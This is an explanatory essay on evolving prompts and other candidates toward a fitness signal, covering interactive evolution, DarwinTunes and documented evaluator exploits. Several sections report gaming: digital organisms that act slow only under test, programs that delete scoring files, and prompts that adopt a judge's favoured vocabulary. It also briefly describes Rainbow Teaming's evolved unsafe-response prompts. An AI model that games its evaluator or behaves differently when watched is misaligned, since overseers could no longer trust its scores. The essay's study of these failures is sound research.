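# What evolutionary computation teaches about evolving prompts toward a fitness signal

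## What does it mean to evolve inputs toward a fitness signal?

Evolutionary computation is a family of computer search methods that imitate natural selection. A program starts with a set of candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, keeps the better ones and makes new candidates by changing or combining those it kept. It repeats this process, often for many rounds. The candidates can be almost anything that a computer can store and alter, such as strings of bits, robot bodies, circuits or other programs. Recently, researchers have also used these methods to evolve prompts, the texts that people give to language models.

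In *Evolutionary Computing*, Eiben and Schoenauer trace the idea to the 1950s and identify three separate starts in the 1960s: Fogel's evolutionary programming and Holland's genetic algorithms in the United States, and Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies in Germany. Researchers began to treat these as variants of one technology only in the early 1990s. The variants differ in what they evolve and how they alter it, but they all use the same loop, which is now applied to prompts.

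### One generation by hand

The population is the set of candidates that exist at one time. A generation is one round of scoring, selection and variation. The fitness signal is the score, and the evaluator is the person or code that produces it.

Suppose someone wants a prompt that gets a language model to write good summaries of news articles. They have twenty articles, each with a summary by a journalist. Their evaluator is a short program that calculates what share of the words in the journalist's summary also appear in the model's summary, then averages this share over the twenty articles. The population has four prompts, and the scores are invented.

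| Prompt | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Summarise this article. | 41 |
| Summarise this article in one sentence. | 33 |
| Summarise this article for a busy reader. | 38 |
| Summarise this article, naming everyone involved. | 47 |

The selection rule replaces the lowest scorer with an offspring of the highest. The program therefore drops the one-sentence prompt, copies the fourth prompt, and changes the copy to "Summarise this article, naming everyone involved and giving every figure." A change to a single parent is called a mutation, and this one completes the generation. At the start of the next generation, the evaluator gives the new prompt 55, which raises the best score from 47 to 55 and the population's average from about 40 to about 45. Crossover, the other common kind of variation, would have combined parts of two parents and might have produced "Summarise this article for a busy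 reader, naming everyone involved."

Real systems mostly use larger populations and gentler selection. In tournament selection, for instance, the program draws a few candidates at random and lets the best of them breed, so a mediocre candidate sometimes gets through. This helps keep the population varied. Selection raises scores but reduces variety, and variation restores it. Eiben and Schoenauer describe a working system as a balance between selection and variation, and they found little theory on how to set that balance.

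A standard genetic algorithm runs this loop on strings of bits. Mutation flips a few bits, and crossover swaps segments between two strings. Genetic programming runs the loop on computer programs, usually represented as trees. Crossover swaps a branch of one program with a branch of another, and the evaluator has to run each program to score it.

If the person wanted a summary short enough to read on a phone, the one-sentence prompt that dropped out may have been the best of the four. It scored worst because a short summary has fewer chances to include the journalist's words. For the same reason, the prompt "Repeat the article in full" would score very well, and nothing in the procedure would stop it from replacing the other prompts.

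### What changes and what earns the score

The program in the example rewrote prompts but scored only the summaries they produced. Evolutionary computation borrows two terms from biology for this distinction. The genotype is what mutation and crossover alter, and the phenotype is what the evaluator judges. In genetic programming, the code changes and the evaluator scores its behaviour. In evolutionary robotics, the numbers that set a controller change and the evaluator scores the distance the robot walks.

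With prompts, there is a language model between the two. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) gives a clear example. The genome is a string of instructions, and any non-empty string is valid. A frozen model, whose weights do not change, follows the instructions to summarize dialogues, and a standard formula compares the wording of its summaries with that of reference summaries. The run starts with ten prompts, caps the population at ten, and lasts thirty generations. The paper calls the scoring examples a "held-out" set, but they are used to choose which prompts survive. They are therefore not held out in the stricter sense that matters for evidence, which requires that the test cases play no part in choosing or changing the candidates.

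A prompt affects its score only through a model's behaviour, which makes the score hard to predict from the text. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a one-line instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal while a long addition does very little. Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can earn different scores on two tries. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) compares prompts in its crossover step by the problems on which each did best. Because a single win may be luck, it has a model judge whether some principle in the prompt explains the win.

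### Where the score comes from

The evaluator can be a person who picks favourites from the candidates, as in interactive evolution. It can be a program, as in GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software and counts how many tests each repaired program passes. It can be a simulator, as when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in 1994 and used their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds as their fitness. It can also be a learned model, either a network trained to predict human ratings or a language model given a list of criteria. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents the language-model judge as a way to automate interactive evolution by having the model give the subjective scores that people used to give.

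These evaluators differ in how much computation they need and in the mistakes they make. Eiben and Schoenauer put scoring at 99% of the computation in most real-world problems, so it is always tempting to replace a good evaluator with one that needs less.

The selection step receives only a number for each candidate, or at least a ranking, and uses it to decide which candidates to keep. It has no access to the designer's reasons for choosing that number. Eiben and Schoenauer note that the fitness function "very often is the only information about the problem" that the algorithm has. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare the process to horse breeding, with the fitness function in the breeder's place, and they describe the usual mistake as confusing a map with the territory. In one of their cases, GenProg was run on a faulty sorting program,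 and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

Older systems varied candidates at random, but when prompts are evolved, a language model usually writes the new candidates, and it may have read a description of the task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also shows the rewriting model a record of what went wrong, such as error messages or failed criteria, alongside the score. So some of the designer's purpose can influence which candidates get proposed. It has no such influence on which ones stay, because a new prompt enters GEPA's pool only if its average score on a small batch of tasks beats its parent's.

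A designer can also build more of the purpose into selection. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a product in which language models and fixed rules together score the evolving prompts, and any prompt that breaks a business rule is either filtered out or given a fitness of zero. This protects the requirements that the rules check, but a requirement nobody wrote down remains unprotected, like the wish for short summaries in the example above.

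### Kinds of prompt population

The most common kind of evolved input is the instruction prompt, a text that tells a model how to do a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) names two founding systems, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder. EvoPrompt used a language model for mutation and crossover instead of randomly editing characters. Promptbreeder also evolved the instructions for mutating prompts.

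GEPA shows how much such a prompt can change. In one task, which requires answering questions with facts from several documents, one of the system's prompts produces the second search query. It began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The evolved version is about a page long. It includes an instruction to look for documents the first search missed, a warning against rephrasing the original question, and an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago. Across six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues report that evolving prompts while keeping the model's weights fixed gave an average gain of 6% over a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the weights, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. The Madeira example presumably came from one of the questions used during evolution. It may well be good advice in general, but it shows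 how material from the scoring cases can end up in the candidate.

The second main kind of evolved prompt is the training problem, which is evolved to be useful for a model to train on. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) evolves mathematics problems alongside the model that learns from them, and the same model writes the mutations. In one problem, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so it needs 2,048 minutes to cover the whole city. One rewrite moves the fog into a scientific experiment and keeps the quantities. Another adds a sentence about fog creeping over the rooftops, which doesn't affect the answer. A third changes the fog's speed and has it slow steadily to half, which changes the answer to 384.

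The fitness signal for these problems is learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the model gets the problem right. It is 0.25 when p is one half, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. An instruction prompt should get as many answers right as possible, whereas a training problem scores highest when the model gets it right half the time. Learnability is also a less direct measure of what the designer wants, because the goal is a better model after training and learnability is a guess about which problems will produce one. Röpke and colleagues expect unsolvable problems to drop out, because their p is zero. But a badly worded problem that the model happens to get "right" half the time would receive the highest possible score.

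A third kind is adversarial test prompts, which are evolved to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find the weakness before others do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, includes Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system that evolves a varied set of prompts likely to draw unsafe responses from a target model. A high score is supposed to mean that the target gave an unsafe response.

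### What would count as evidence

Populations in older evolutionary systems failed in many documented ways. They exploited gaps in the evaluator, favored candidates that had only been lucky, shrank to near-copies of one ancestor, and could cycle through the same strategies when two populations scored each other. Prompt populations might fail in the same ways because selection works the same way, but it's unclear which failures will carry over because variation works differently. A language model can draw on information about what a sorted list is for, so it might never propose an empty list to pass a sorting test, or it might propose one sooner than random mutation would.

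A high score from the evaluator does not by itself show that the work is good. In Wahi's account, the clearest sign of trouble is a step at which the evaluator's average score rises while the quality of the work, measured by someone else and by other means, falls. A rise in score with no change in quality also counts. In Wahi's example, a mutation in a production system adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of the system's explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change. This is one observation from a working product rather than a controlled experiment, but it includes both measurements that such a claim needs.

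An inaccurate evaluator makes selection keep the wrong candidates only if its errors favour some candidates over others, as the word count favoured long summaries. If S were Q plus ten points for every candidate, every score would be wrong, but selection would still keep the right ones because their order would be unchanged.

The second measurement also has to be independent of whatever the prompt may have exploited, whether that is the test cases or the judge. Wahi notes that fresh test cases with the same judge will expose a prompt that has memorised its old cases, but can miss a trick that works on that judge everywhere. A different judge on the old cases can catch the trick but miss the memorisation. Repeating the evolutionary run matters too. Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of a single run meaningless and describe more than fifteen independent runs as typical.

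*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends that reports of an exploit give the number of runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, whether the model had a chance to inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. The last item is probably the most useful for comparison with older systems, because it tests the mechanism as well as the symptom. Rainbow Teaming is a rough example. Its first evaluator was a classifier that estimated how likely a response was to be unsafe, and the search filled its store with prompts whose safe responses the classifier mistook for unsafe ones. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the system, recalled to Dharna and colleagues that a judge that compares responses was harder to fool. He gave no figures, but the failure eased when the team changed the evaluator, which suggests the evaluator was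 the cause.

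## What was learned when people did the judging?

Interactive evolution, in which a person gives the scores, suits problems where people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for one, such as pictures, melodies or the sound of a hearing aid. The scores should also match what the designer wants more closely than in other forms of the loop, because the designer can give them. But human judgement has problems too, and the largest is that people can supply so little of it.

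### From biomorphs to 250 papers

*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, credits the biologist Richard Dawkins with the first work of this kind, in 1986. Dawkins's program drew branching figures by applying a growth rule repeatedly, and a few genes set the number and angles of the branches. Dawkins chose figures he liked, the program mutated their genes, and he chose again, until he had a collection of insect-like shapes that he called biomorphs. His choice was the only fitness signal, and it had just two values, picked or not picked.

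In the early 1990s Karl Sims used the same idea to make images. Each genome was an equation that computed a pixel's colour from its position, and genetic programming altered the equations. Adding time to an equation turned the picture into a film. Sims also let exhibition visitors breed their own pictures. Users of SBART, a similar free program, need to know very little. The program displays twenty images, the user selects the best, and the program breeds twenty more from their equations.

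By 2000 the method had spread well beyond art. Takagi's count includes 42 papers on graphics and animation, 29 on industrial design, 20 on searching databases and 14 on fitting hearing aids. In Berlin, three professional coffee tasters judged mixtures of five kinds of bean until they could not tell the evolved blend from the target coffee. Another project evolved web banners and used customers' clicks as the score, so nobody had to do extra work, although a click presumably fell short of what the advertiser wanted. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, counted 1,267 papers on interactive evolution up to 2017.

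### A target in the mind

Takagi describes the method as a search that links a parameter space with a psychological space. In the parameter space, each candidate is a list of numbers, such as branch angles or the settings of a sound filter. In the psychological space, the user has a target in mind, sees or hears what a candidate produces, and scores it by how far it seems to be from that target. The program has no access to the target and uses the scores to choose where to move in the parameter space. The user can ignore the parameters. For example, someone with a hearing aid can judge the sound without understanding the filter settings.

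Interactive evolution puts the actual person in the optimisation loop as a black box. Engineers more usually model the person's taste first and then optimise against the model, but Takagi argues that nobody can model a personal preference perfectly.

When a person does the judging, the best solution is an area of the parameter space rather than a single point, because images the user cannot tell apart are equally good for the search even when their parameters differ. Takagi's example is the design of the next Toyota Camry or Honda Accord, where the designers want several different cars that all give the same impression as earlier models. A police sketch of a suspect, by contrast, has to match one face. An area is easier to hit than a point, which is partly why a person can get a satisfactory result from a short search.

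Takagi also reports an experiment in which subjects lit a computer-generated figure of a woman so that the image gave a requested impression. They had three lights of two types, each with a position, sixteen levels of intensity and an on/off switch. Some subjects adjusted the lights by hand, and others bred lighting designs with an interactive genetic algorithm. The algorithm significantly helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, but not experienced designers. The experienced designers already knew what they wanted and how to get it, so they worked quickly by hand. Novices working by hand relied on trial and error, which took longer than using the algorithm. Most people can tell good lighting from bad, so the novices could choose between designs that they lacked the skill to produce themselves.

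### Asking less of a tired person

Takagi calls fatigue the biggest remaining problem in the field. Unlike a computer, a person gets tired of scoring candidates, which in normal use limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. The population also has to be small. With pictures, it can be no larger than the number that fit on a screen. Sounds and films are harder because they play one after another, so the user has to compare each one with a memory of the others. A small population searches less well and would normally need more generations to compensate, but the user's fatigue prevents this.

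Evolutionary search tends to make good progress early, and Takagi notes that many interactive tasks need only a few generations. In one experiment, children picked the Lego robots whose movements they preferred, and a population of nine produced interesting movement after five to seven generations. Even so, much of the research on interactive evolution has gone into searching more with fewer judgements.

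The simplest remedy for fatigue is a coarser rating scale. People can't reliably say whether a picture deserves 62 points or 63, and trying to decide is tiring. Takagi and others replaced scales of a hundred or more levels with scales of five or seven, which significantly reduced fatigue in tests with people. The coarser scales discard information, and this slowed the search in simulations, but the slowdown became significant only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a human user would have stopped.

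A second remedy is to keep a large population and show the person only part of it. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues tested a version of this, which they call fitness interpolation, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*. The population has 100 candidates, each a string of 100 bits. The user sees nine of them and picks the best, and the program scores every other candidate by the number of places in which it matches the pick. With six-bit strings, for example, if the user picks 110100, then 110000 scores 5 because it differs in one place, and 001011 scores 0 because it differs everywhere.

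To measure how well this worked, Quiroz and colleagues used a task with a known answer, in which the best string is the one with the most ones. They replaced the human users with a program that always picked the displayed string with the most ones. After 20 picks, the best string had about 70 ones. A standard interactive algorithm, with a population of ten and a rating for every candidate in each of 20 generations, needed 200 ratings to do equally well.

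The method rewards resemblance to the user's current favourite, even over improvement. If the user had just picked a string with 55 ones, a perfect string of 100 ones would get a poor score because the two differ in 45 places. The method still makes progress because some new candidates are slightly better than the favourite, and the user picks one of those as the new point of comparison.

The tenfold saving counts only decisions. A user who picks the best of nine candidates still has to look at all nine, so twenty picks mean looking at candidates 180 times, compared with 200 in the standard method. The saving is large if most of the effort goes into choosing a number, but there is hardly any if it goes into looking, listening or reading.

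Other systems predict scores for candidates that the person hasn't seen. One in Takagi's survey estimates scores for 200 candidates from their distance to ones the user has already rated, then displays only the ten with the highest estimates. Some researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores instead. Simple distance is a flawed predictor because it treats all features alike. In a drawing of a face, a change to the eyebrows or mouth alters the impression much more than a change to the hair or nose.

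Methods that worked in simulation did not always make judging less tiring for people. Takagi describes an interface that used predicted scores to arrange candidates in rough order of quality. The predictions were significantly accurate in simulation, but tests with human subjects found no significant reduction in fatigue. Another method sped up the search on seven standard test problems but did not significantly reduce fatigue in people drawing faces. Quiroz and colleagues' result also comes from simulated users, so it is good evidence that the search can work with fewer picks but weaker evidence that people would find it less tiring.

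One remedy that did work with people was to give them more to do. Users building a picture of a face could freeze a feature that already looked right, so that mutation and crossover didn't change it. Each step took 30% longer, but the search finished sooner overall and the final picture was significantly closer to the target face.

### When the judgement moves

People also change their minds, and Takagi separates two ways this happens: the target can shift, or it can stay the same while the person's estimate of the distance to it varies. They also score candidates against the others in front of them, so a picture that earned five out of five in the first generation might earn two in the tenth, when everything around it is better. A program that learns from old scores will treat this change as noise.

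Takagi reports that fluctuations in people's ratings do little harm to the search, based on simulations that used fluctuations measured in real ratings. Pei and Takagi are more cautious, writing that algorithms sensitive to noise will perform poorly with human scores and should filter the scores first.

Quiroz and colleagues tested how much noise is too much. They added a random error to the number of ones the simulated user perceived in each string, so it sometimes picked the second or third best string. The table shows the average number of ones in the best string at the end of the run when the program asked for a pick every five generations.

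| Typical size of the error, in ones | User sees the nine highest scorers | User sees nine at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| 1 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

The best of nine random strings would have about 57 ones, so a user with errors of five ones had made very little progress. Smaller errors did less damage, particularly when the user saw a random selection. The nine highest scorers are those that most resemble the last pick, so after a bad pick the user has nothing better to switch to. A random nine usually includes some variety, so the user can correct the mistake.

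So Takagi's claim seems right for moderate errors, at least if the display leaves the user a way back. But these errors were random, so they partly cancelled out. If a user gradually comes to prefer yellow to blue, their judgments shift in one direction, and the population will follow. Quiroz and colleagues point out that this can be good, because people often use such a system to find out what they want. It would be less welcome if the aim were supposed to stay fixed.

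### Thousands of listeners

Another way to avoid fatigue is to use a crowd. *Evolution of music by public choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, a website where 6,931 people rated short loops of music over 2,513 generations. That is more than a hundred times the number of generations one person can usually rate.

The program kept a population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long and made of artificial sounds. The researchers decided in advance that every loop would have four bars of four beats and use the Western twelve-tone scale. MacCallum told Inside Science (*Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes*, 2012) that they avoided real instruments because a listener's dislike of, say, the accordion might have affected the scores.

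Listeners rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". After each batch of twenty was rated, the program paired up the ten highest-rated loops and mixed the musical material of each pair, with some random mutation, to make twenty new loops (*On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, Imperial College London, 2012). These replaced the whole batch, including the parents.

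Inside Science reports a total of 85,533 ratings and 50,480 loops. Listeners gave about twelve ratings each on average, which is unlikely to have tired anyone, but loops received fewer than two each, so whether a loop bred depended on the opinion of one or two strangers. Selection still worked, which supports Takagi's view that the search can succeed despite noisy judgements.

To test whether the music was improving, the researchers had people rate loops from different generations without knowing which generation each came from. The ratings from the run itself could not show this, because listeners may have expected more as the loops got better. Appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. Chord clarity and rhythmic complexity, which the researchers measured with software, also rose and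 levelled off at around the same time. New Atlas reports that by generation 100 the selected loops scored far higher on both traits than a control population that bred without human choice.

The music stopped improving before the loops reached the combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity that MacCallum and colleagues estimated listeners would like most, which suggests that eight-second loops could still have become better. The researchers attributed most of the stall to offspring resembling their parents less and less, rather than to weaker selection, which could have happened if, for instance, all the loops had become equally pleasant. They separated these causes with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring.

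Progress stops when mixing and mutation remove as much appeal as selection adds. In an invented example, the average loop has an appeal of 3.0 and the loops that breed average 3.4, a gain of 0.4 from selection. If mixing and mutation lower the offspring's appeal by 0.1, the next batch averages 3.3. If they lower it by 0.4, the next batch averages 3.0 again, and so will later batches, however carefully people listen. The program presumably copied no worse in generation 1,000 than in generation 10. But random noise has little to spoil, whereas a good loop may depend on notes that work together, which crossover can separate. MacCallum told New Atlas that "the reproduction mechanism is not as sophisticated as Nature's". More raters would not have solved this problem, and the team planned to adjust the rates of mutation and recombination instead.

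Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, had a different objection. She told Inside Science that much of what people value in Western music is how a composer develops material over a long time, and an eight-second loop has no room for that. The raters could choose only among loops the program could make.

Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment, *µTunes*, in which listeners on a website heard two melodies and chose the better one. People usually find this easier than giving a score, but ranking a population of 100 takes many comparisons. About 7,000 votes produced only 45 generations, or roughly 155 votes per generation, compared with about 34 ratings per generation in DarwinTunes.

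The voters were asked only for their preferences among the melodies. Under their choices, the sequence of notes became simpler and more repetitive, and the rhythm became more varied. Sidorov and colleagues also ran the process with coin tosses in place of votes. Rhythm changed in this control too, because of a flaw in the crossover step, but it changed more under human choice. Small preferences that the voters might not have been able to describe had added up over the generations.

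### People rating prompts

Most of these limits also apply when people judge a language model's output. The summarization experiment in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) used ten prompts and thirty generations. Suppose a person replaced its scoring formula. Ten prompts fit easily on a screen, but the person would have to judge the summaries they produce. If each generation brought ten new prompts and the person read just five summaries per prompt, they would read 1,500 summaries over the whole run. They would have read 1,000 by generation 20, when Takagi expects even a patient user to stop.

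Text is also more like music than pictures in this respect. A reader can't take in ten summaries at a glance, so they have to compare each one with their memory of the others. To judge whether a summary is accurate, they must also know the original dialogue. A loop in DarwinTunes sounded the same every time it played, but a model can produce a good summary and then a poor one from the same prompt, so a prompt's ratings vary because of the model as well as the rater.

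Coarse rating scales should help people judge text as much as they helped with pictures, and many people can share the reading. Picking one favourite from a set of nine saves less effort than it did with pictures, because reading all nine is most of the work.

Fitness interpolation is the most doubtful of the remedies. It assumes that similar candidates deserve similar scores, but Wahi observed that the length of an edit to a prompt is a poor guide to its effect. Two prompts that share nearly all their words may therefore deserve very different ratings. A program could compare the outputs instead, as the method of Quiroz and colleagues allows. It would then have to run every prompt in the population, and it would need a measure of text similarity that gives weight to the same things as the reader. The eyebrows and hair in drawings of faces presented the same difficulty.

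## How did evolved populations score well without doing the task?

People quickly tire of scoring candidates, so most evolutionary systems use a program or simulator instead. A program can score thousands of candidates overnight, but it checks only what its author thought to write down. Researchers have often learned what they left out when a population evolved an exploit, a way to score well without doing what they wanted.

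For decades, most of these cases circulated as stories. A researcher who noticed an exploit would fix the scoring, rerun the experiment and publish only the run that worked. Lehman and colleagues collected the stories by writing to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, chose 32 and made the contributors co-authors, so the published accounts are first-hand. Some of the 32 describe good but unexpected solutions, such as a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when its designers searched for a gait that kept all six feet off the ground.

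Some candidates exploited something the measure left out, a fault in the evaluator, or a pattern in the tests. Others behaved differently during the test or damaged the evaluator. A repair that works for one of these exploits may do nothing for another.

### A measure that leaves something out

Karl Sims wanted his block creatures to walk and scored them on ground speed, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A tall tower has a lot of potential energy, which turns into motion as it falls. Some towers somersaulted, which carried them further.

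Suppose a ten-metre tower topples and its middle lands five metres from where it started. Over a ten-second trial, it averages half a metre per second without moving a joint. A tower twice as tall would average twice as much, so every mutation that added height would raise the score a little, whereas a mutation that produced half of a working leg would probably not raise it at all. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed, so the towers had already fallen when scoring started.

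Christian Gagné and others used evolution to design a lens system. Their design performed twice as well as two families of designs that another optimisation method had identified as probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, presumably because any lens designer would already know to avoid such a thick lens.

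William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and hoped for something like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms, and the score was the energy the model calculated. The search produced a very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next run reached another excellent score by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

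In a third case, Marc Schoenauer was trying to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. The fitness function was standard in geology, and the search found layouts that scored very well. But an expert saw chaotic piles of angular rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. A measure like this can work well for specialists for years because they apply it only to candidates that already make sense, whereas an evolutionary search also applies it to candidates that no specialist would propose.

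Adding the missing requirement can produce a new exploit, as it did when Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still, because its centre of gravity was already high.

Krcah therefore changed the measure to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a tower standing still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well as before. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. When Krcah watched them move, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. The score was the height the foot reached, so a longer pole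 scored higher.

Both measures rewarded height, and neither required the whole body to leave the ground. Lehman and colleagues end their account with the falling poles and describe no third measure. Scoring the gap beneath whichever block is lowest at each moment would probably have excluded the poles, though it might have allowed a different exploit.

### A faulty evaluator

Sometimes the measure is reasonable but the code miscalculates it for some candidates. When Sims moved on to swimming, his simulator used a simple approximation of how each body part moved from one instant to the next. The errors were small in ordinary movement but built up when a part moved quickly. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In the jumping experiments, a creature that knocked two of its own corners together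 in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code and shot into the air.

Nick Cheney's soft robots exploited a shortcut meant to save computing time. The simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells because it treated them as more stable. The population evolved into robots with only a few cells. During a long step, the bottom of such a robot could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing the robot out, which gave it free energy, and the robots vibrated across the ground. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum size, increase the damping where a robot touched the ground and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

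In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly without putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations to evolve, but almost perfect ones appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore gave some of the most violent landings a perfect score for keeping the force low.

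The evaluator can also be a set of opponents. Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that opened with such a move because it won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

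A simulator can be accurate for nearly every candidate and still be useless as a fitness signal. Suppose it is wrong about only ten of 10,000 candidates but gives all ten a perfect score. A program that keeps the ten best will keep only those ten. A learned evaluator can fail the same way, as researchers found when they evolved images to fool image classifiers.

### A pattern in the tests

A correct evaluator with a sensible measure can still reward the wrong thing if the test cases have something in common. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied why neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones. Their simulated agents met a series of objects, such as apples and mushrooms, and received a reward or punishment for eating each one. The researchers changed which objects were poisonous each generation so that the agents would have to learn this during their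 lives.

Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could do well by eating every second object without identifying any of them. It needed only its last reward, which it reversed to decide whether to eat the next object. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The exploit stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

A smaller example shows such a pattern line by line. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, ran GenProg on faulty programs that students had written for a course. One of these was supposed to return the median, or middle value, of three numbers. It passed five of the six tests that GenProg used to score its repairs:

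| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 |

The student's program failed on 2, 0, 1, the only test in which the second number is smaller than the first. The correct answer there happens to be the third number. One of GenProg's repairs added a rule that usually returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. The repaired program passed all six tests, but given 6, 2, 8 it wrongly returns 8. On a separate set of seven tests, the original program passed six and the repaired one five.

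An evolved population may also exploit a pattern shared by the test surroundings rather than the test inputs. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Thompson had scored every candidate on the same chip in the same room, so the scores did not favour circuits that would work elsewhere.

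### A recognisable test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. An organism that performs certain calculations runs faster and so replicates faster. Ofria tried to prevent replication rates from rising so that this extra speed wouldn't confuse the results of his study of how organisms become robust to harmful mutations.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise.

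The test environment supplied the same inputs every time. Some organisms evolved code that stopped them replicating when those inputs appeared, so they seemed harmless in the test and replicated quickly afterwards. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the organisms didn't need to be aware of the test. The system deleted mutants that replicated quickly in the test, so the fast mutants that survived were those that happened to stop replicating there.

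Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. Randomising had stopped the agents that ate every second object. Here it helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the calculations that made them faster at random, only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test. Organisms that passed then replicated faster in the main environment.

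The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could look slow in one short test and be fast later, but it was much harder to gain an advantage undetected when the system tracked replication itself.

### Damage to the evaluator

An evolved program may run on the same computer as its evaluator, with permission to change the files that the evaluator needs. In one GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they didn't work. One program had deleted the text files, and when they were missing, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

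This exploit is unusual because the program that caused it gained no advantage over its rivals. Once every candidate has a perfect score, selection can't distinguish between them, and the search is over. The exploit took a single accidental deletion rather than gradual improvement over generations.

GenProg's evaluator also failed when GenProg tried to repair the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP programming language. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that the script that ran the tests was written in PHP. GenProg ran this script on the newly patched interpreter instead of a clean copy, so a patch could change the result of its own test.

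When GenProg evolved patches for the PHP interpreter, its evaluator accepted a patch if part of the test script's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, was zero. That part was also zero when a patch broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script, so the evaluator accepted those patches too. Only 29 of the accepted PHP patches passed all the tests. A natural fix is to run the tests with an interpreter that the patch can't change.

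### How often does it happen?

The 32 stories come from many laboratories, and the mechanisms are usually clear enough to follow step by step, so they are good evidence that these things happen. But they don't show how often, because Lehman and colleagues chose them as a "greatest hits" collection and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is an informed opinion, and they suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common such mismatches are.

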